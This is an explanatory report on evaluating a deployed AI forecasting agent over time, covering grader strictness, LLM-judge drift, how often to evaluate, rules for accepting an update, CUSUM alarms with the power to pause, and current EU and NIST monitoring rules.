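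Two reviewers did nearly all the scoring. The first scored interviews in every batch. The second joined on 21 May, scored about half of each later batch, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches. From early May to 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 standard deviations on a constant scale, but the second reviewer's arrival lowered the raw average by 0.34. Over the whole five months, the raw average rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted score rose by 0.102, so a manager looking only at the raw average would have seen almost no improvement.

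The adjustment is a two-way model with terms for the batch and the reviewer, the same kind of model that ForecastBench uses for question difficulty. Both reviewers scored interviews from the same batches, so unless one of them got harder interviews, a gap between their scores within a batch can't come from a change in the agent. If the second reviewer had replaced the first, nobody could have told the new reviewer's strictness from a decline in the agent.

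The result holds up well. The first reviewer's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. Applicants' complaints about interviews also fell, with support tickets down about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. But the adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant, and the gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. If both had become more lenient together, that would have appeared in the model as an improvement in the agent. The mix of applicants also changed, and the recordings contain no information about who was on the call.

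One number can't describe a reviewer's strictness. The second reviewer scored delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than the first but flagged serious failures in fewer interviews (2.0% versus 5.0%). They disagreed most on matters of degree, such as when a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video froze.

Forecasting has firmer results than interviewing, such as whether a port reopened, but a change of grader can still distort them. If a new grader overlooks 5% of the reopenings and records them as No, perfectly calibrated forecasts of 90% appear to get worse by 0.036 on the Brier score, nearly twice the decline of 0.02 that the company wants to detect. Comparing the current version with an older one that gives similar forecasts offers some protection, because the grader's errors would affect both about as much. Raw scores and calibration figures have no such protection.

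Companies may also grade the agent's reasoning, because they can do so on the day of the forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. Graders then have to judge how good the reasoning is, and their strictness matters much more. Even a detailed checklist can miss a decline. When a test version of Zara deteriorated between mid-May and the end of June, the reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while the nine checklist scores barely changed. The company should therefore also ask its graders for an overall mark.

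### Language models as graders

If a language model does the grading, each new version is in effect a new reviewer. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points, although every model's marks correlated about equally well with the human ones (0.47 to 0.56). A company that chose its grader by that correlation would not know how strict the grader was.

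Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness shifted in all five, by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 then marked them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. The direction of the next shift is therefore hard to guess. Averaging repeated marks from the same model for each essay made the marks more consistent but didn't remove the bias.

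The remedy takes fairly little grading. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version separately on 100 essays with human marks, the false decline of 133 points disappeared on average. The shipping company could do the same with a fixed set of old forecasts and their written reasoning. It should save every mark, because a provider can withdraw a model, as happened with one of the 12 during the study, and the company could then no longer run the old grader for comparison.

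These were essays, and a model that only decides whether a port reopened has less room to be strict, but it could still start voiding ambiguous questions more readily. When the company changes the model that resolves its questions, it should run the old and new models on the same questions for a few weeks and have a person review any disagreements.

### How long an evaluation stays informative

Zara's performance also changed when micro1 hadn't updated it. The largest jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged update to the live version. Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell whether someone had changed a setting outside the logged code, the provider had altered the model, or the applicants were different.

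They estimate that such unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a typical week, which is a variance of 0.0074. If nobody evaluates the agent, this variance accumulates. The biggest change they measured around an update was 0.20, which has a square of 0.04. The uncertainty left over from the last evaluation was about 0.003, so the accumulated uncertainty reaches the size of that update after

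(0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 = 5 weeks.

After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest update had happened. The five-week estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to measure a rate of drift well. The agent also drifted in a few jumps rather than a little every week. The estimate is specific to Zara, but the company can make the same calculation from its own log.

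How often to evaluate depends on costs as well as drift. Let *c* be the cost of one evaluation and *h* the number of weeks between evaluations. The drift rate *q* is the variance that builds up each week, and the loss weight *k* is the number of dollars a week that the company loses for each unit of variance in its estimate of the agent. Right after an evaluation the added variance is zero, and just before the next one it is *qh*, so on average it is *qh*/2. The average weekly cost is then

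*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*h*² + *kq*/2, equals zero, which gives

*h*\* = √(2*c* / (*kq*)).

Suppose a review of the agent's reasoning and resolutions costs $1,000, and each week without one adds $80 to the weekly loss from relying on outdated evidence. Then *c* is 1,000, *kq* is 80, and the best interval is √(2,000/80) = √25 = 5 weeks. The match with Zara's five weeks is a coincidence. At this interval, reviews and outdated evidence each cost an average of $200 a week.

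The company doesn't need to know these numbers precisely. Reviewing every ten weeks instead of five would cost $100 + $400 = $500 a week, only 25% more than the minimum. The standard deviation of the drift in Zhang and Esposito's data could plausibly be about half or twice their estimate. The best interval would then be about twice or half as long, and a firm that relied on the estimate would pay at most 29% more than the minimum.

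The formula's assumptions are more of a concern:

- An evaluation leaves little uncertainty compared with the drift that follows. A review of ten forecasts wouldn't.
- The agent drifts at a steady rate in no particular direction. After a known update, the company should evaluate at once rather than wait for the next date.
- Losses grow with the square of the error in the company's estimate, so being twice as wrong costs four times as much.
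- The company can act on what it finds. If it would keep using the agent in the same way whatever the result, the evaluation is worth nothing. Zara's reviewers reported every two weeks, but the live version changed only three times in five months.

The formula also assumes that an evaluation describes the agent as it is today. If outcomes take four weeks to arrive, the evidence is at least four weeks old, which adds 4 × $80 = $320 to the weekly cost however often the company evaluates. Only faster evidence, such as canaries or questions with short deadlines, can reduce that $320. Scoring resolved forecasts costs almost nothing, so the company should do it every week and use the formula for work that takes people's time.

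### Rules for accepting an update

Teams that test many changes and keep the ones that seem to help can easily mistake random variation for improvement. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rule written in advance prevents this. The researchers took a published agent that answers research questions about company accounts and ran it seven times, unchanged, on the same 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria in each run, and a run cost up to 17% less than the one before it.

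An automated system then proposed changes to the agent, tested each one on the 18 questions and kept those that seemed to help. In one series it tried to cut costs, and in another to raise accuracy. With the first accuracy change it kept, the agent met seven more criteria, the same as the difference between two of the identical runs.

Galeone and colleagues had set aside nine other questions for a final test, and they wrote down the rule for judging it before they saw any results. A saving would count only if the whole 95% interval for the new cost was below 83% of the old cost, a threshold that matched the largest drop between consecutive identical runs. A gain in accuracy would count only if its whole interval was above zero.

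| | On the 18 questions used for development | On the nine new questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to cut costs | Cost fell to 33% | Cost fell to 34% (22 to 58%) | Passed |
| Changes to raise accuracy | +14 points | +1.5 points (−5.3 to +7.2) | Failed |

Most of the saving came from using a cheaper model to read documents, which works for any company's accounts. The changes meant to improve accuracy were instructions about ambiguous terms in particular development questions, and they didn't help with new questions. Without the second test, the team would have reported a gain of 14 points.

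Under this rule, even a fairly serious loss of accuracy could count as noise when there are only nine questions. The cheaper agent's accuracy fell by 3.7 points, with an interval from −8.9 to +1.1. The rule classes that fall as noise, but the data are also compatible with a loss of nearly nine points. A company that bases expensive decisions on its forecasts should accept an update only if tests show that it is not worse by more than a set margin.

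*Test Before You Deploy* adds that an update should meet a separate standard in each category of risk, because a good average can hide a serious failure in one of them. It does not specify how to choose the thresholds. The shipping company could reasonably start by basing them on sample sizes. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 780 questions, with 260 each on storms, strikes and other closures. The company accepts the new version if the 95% interval for the change in Brier score rules out a worsening of 0.02 or more overall and 0.05 or more in each category.

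With the standard deviation of 0.2 used earlier, the overall change has a standard error of 0.0072. A version that is really worse by 0.02 would pass the overall test only 2.5% of the time, and an equally good one would pass 80% of the time. The categories need the wider margin because each has only 260 questions. If the questions come in groups of ten that depend on the same events, with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, an equally good version would pass the overall test only 31% of the time. The company would then need a longer trial or a wider margin, and should choose one before seeing any outcomes.

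### A schedule for one year

Suppose the shipping company wants to replace its agent with a new version. In this invented schedule, its planners ask 40 questions a week and the company adds a standing set of 20, for a total of 60. Every question has a 30-day deadline.

| When | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | Writes down the rule for accepting the new version and the alarm thresholds. Sends 100 canaries twice to find out how often answers change by chance |
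| Weeks 1–13 | Runs both versions on all 60 questions a week. Planners see only the old version's forecasts |
| Weeks 14–18 | Keeps both versions running while the last of the 780 questions resolve, then applies the rule once |
| Week 19 | Launches the new version if it passed. The old one continues in the background |
| Every week | Sends the canaries again, and adds the latest week whose deadlines have all passed to a CUSUM chart |
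| Every four weeks | Reports the score for the latest complete group of 240 questions |
| Every five weeks | Has people grade the reasoning behind a sample of forecasts and recheck their outcomes. Two graders share part of each sample |
| Weeks 18, 36 and 49 | Compares the planners' actual reliance with the best weight, separately for storms and strikes |

The trial takes more than four months. A four-week trial would have only 240 questions and could reliably rule out only a worsening of about 0.036 or more. The shorter trial may be acceptable in an emergency, for instance if the provider is about to withdraw the old model. The company can also launch the new version earlier for decisions where a mistake would do little harm.

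Keeping the old version running is the largest expense. At $8 per forecast, it costs $480 a week, or about $25,000 a year, while ten reviews cost $10,000. Avoiding one stranding would save enough to pay for both. Planners can also use the old version if the new one fails. The company should plot the simple rule's score as well, to catch faults that affect both versions.

Scoring a week only after all its forecasts have resolved avoids the bias from questions that resolve early. The trust reviews come late in the year to avoid the same bias, because the forecasts from the first 13 weeks after launch don't all resolve until week 36.

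### Alarms and the power to pause

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 6 of the 100 canaries normally cross the planner's 60% threshold by chance. If the planner investigates whenever 15 or more cross it, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% a week, or roughly 5% over the year. If a change to the model raised the rate from 6% to 20%, this check would have a 92% chance of catching it in the first week.

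For the CUSUM chart, the company plots the new version's Brier score minus the old one's, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. If the company knows the usual difference exactly, false alarms should be about 938 weeks apart on average. But it has estimated that difference from 13 weeks of results, and if the estimate is off by one standard error in the unfavorable direction, the average falls to about 119 weeks. With the same error, a threshold of 4 would reduce the average to about 67 weeks, which is uncomfortably short. If the company wants a guaranteed limit on false alarms, it can run an e-process alongside the chart.

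Somebody needs the authority to act on an alarm. Planners may ignore any single forecast, as long as they log the reason. The person in charge of the evaluation, who should not report to the team that builds the agent, may pause the new version for one subject or for all of them without asking anyone. That person and the head of operations must both agree to restart it, after they have found the cause or the agent has passed a new test.

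During a pause, planners see the old version's forecasts, or the simple rule's if the fault affects both versions. The paused version keeps forecasting in the background so that the company has evidence of whether it has recovered. A canary alarm should lead to a pause the same day, since switching to the old version has almost no downside. An alarm on the chart is based on forecasts at least a month old, so the company should first check whether somebody has already fixed the problem.

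### What the company could detect, and when

The table shows the average time from the start of a decline to an alarm on the chart, including the 30 days that questions take to resolve. The calculation uses the same approximation for CUSUM charts as before. The last column assumes that each week's 60 questions form six groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, and that the company has scaled the chart to allow for this.

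| Decline in Brier score | Independent questions | Questions in linked groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 weeks | 15 weeks |
| 0.03 | 12 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 0.02 | 20 weeks | 63 weeks |
| 0.01 | 68 weeks | almost 4 years |

If the questions are independent, a decline of 0.02 that begins at launch should set off the alarm around week 39. One that begins after week 32 probably won't set it off until the following year. If the questions are linked, the company can't count on detecting a decline of 0.02 during the year. Choosing the 20 standing questions to cover different ports and causes would help more than adding another 20 about the same strike.

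A decline in one subject is easier to detect if that subject has its own chart. Suppose a third of the questions concern strikes, and only the strike forecasts get worse, by 0.06. The overall score then worsens by only 0.02, which takes 20 weeks to detect even if the questions are independent. A separate chart for strikes would raise an alarm after about 11 weeks, because the larger decline more than makes up for the smaller number of questions. Three such charts give false alarms three times as often as one, about once every 313 weeks, which is still rare enough.

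### What current rules require

Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must actively collect and review data on how their systems perform in use. *EU AI Act · Article 72*, an unofficial guide, links this to the duty to report serious incidents and to the separate obligations of organisations that use such systems.

The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, and cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason complying has been harder than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028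 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

The monitoring duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates. Even then, it probably won't cover an agent that helps a shipping company route its own vessels, but it may well cover one that estimates whether a person will repay a loan.

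The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The report, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, divides monitoring into six kinds, including checks on whether a system still works as intended and on how people interact with it. It sets no requirements, but refers federal agencies to a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, for rules on continuous monitoring. Workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards to monitor against and that it was often unclear what to measure. The report lists how often to monitor among the open questions.
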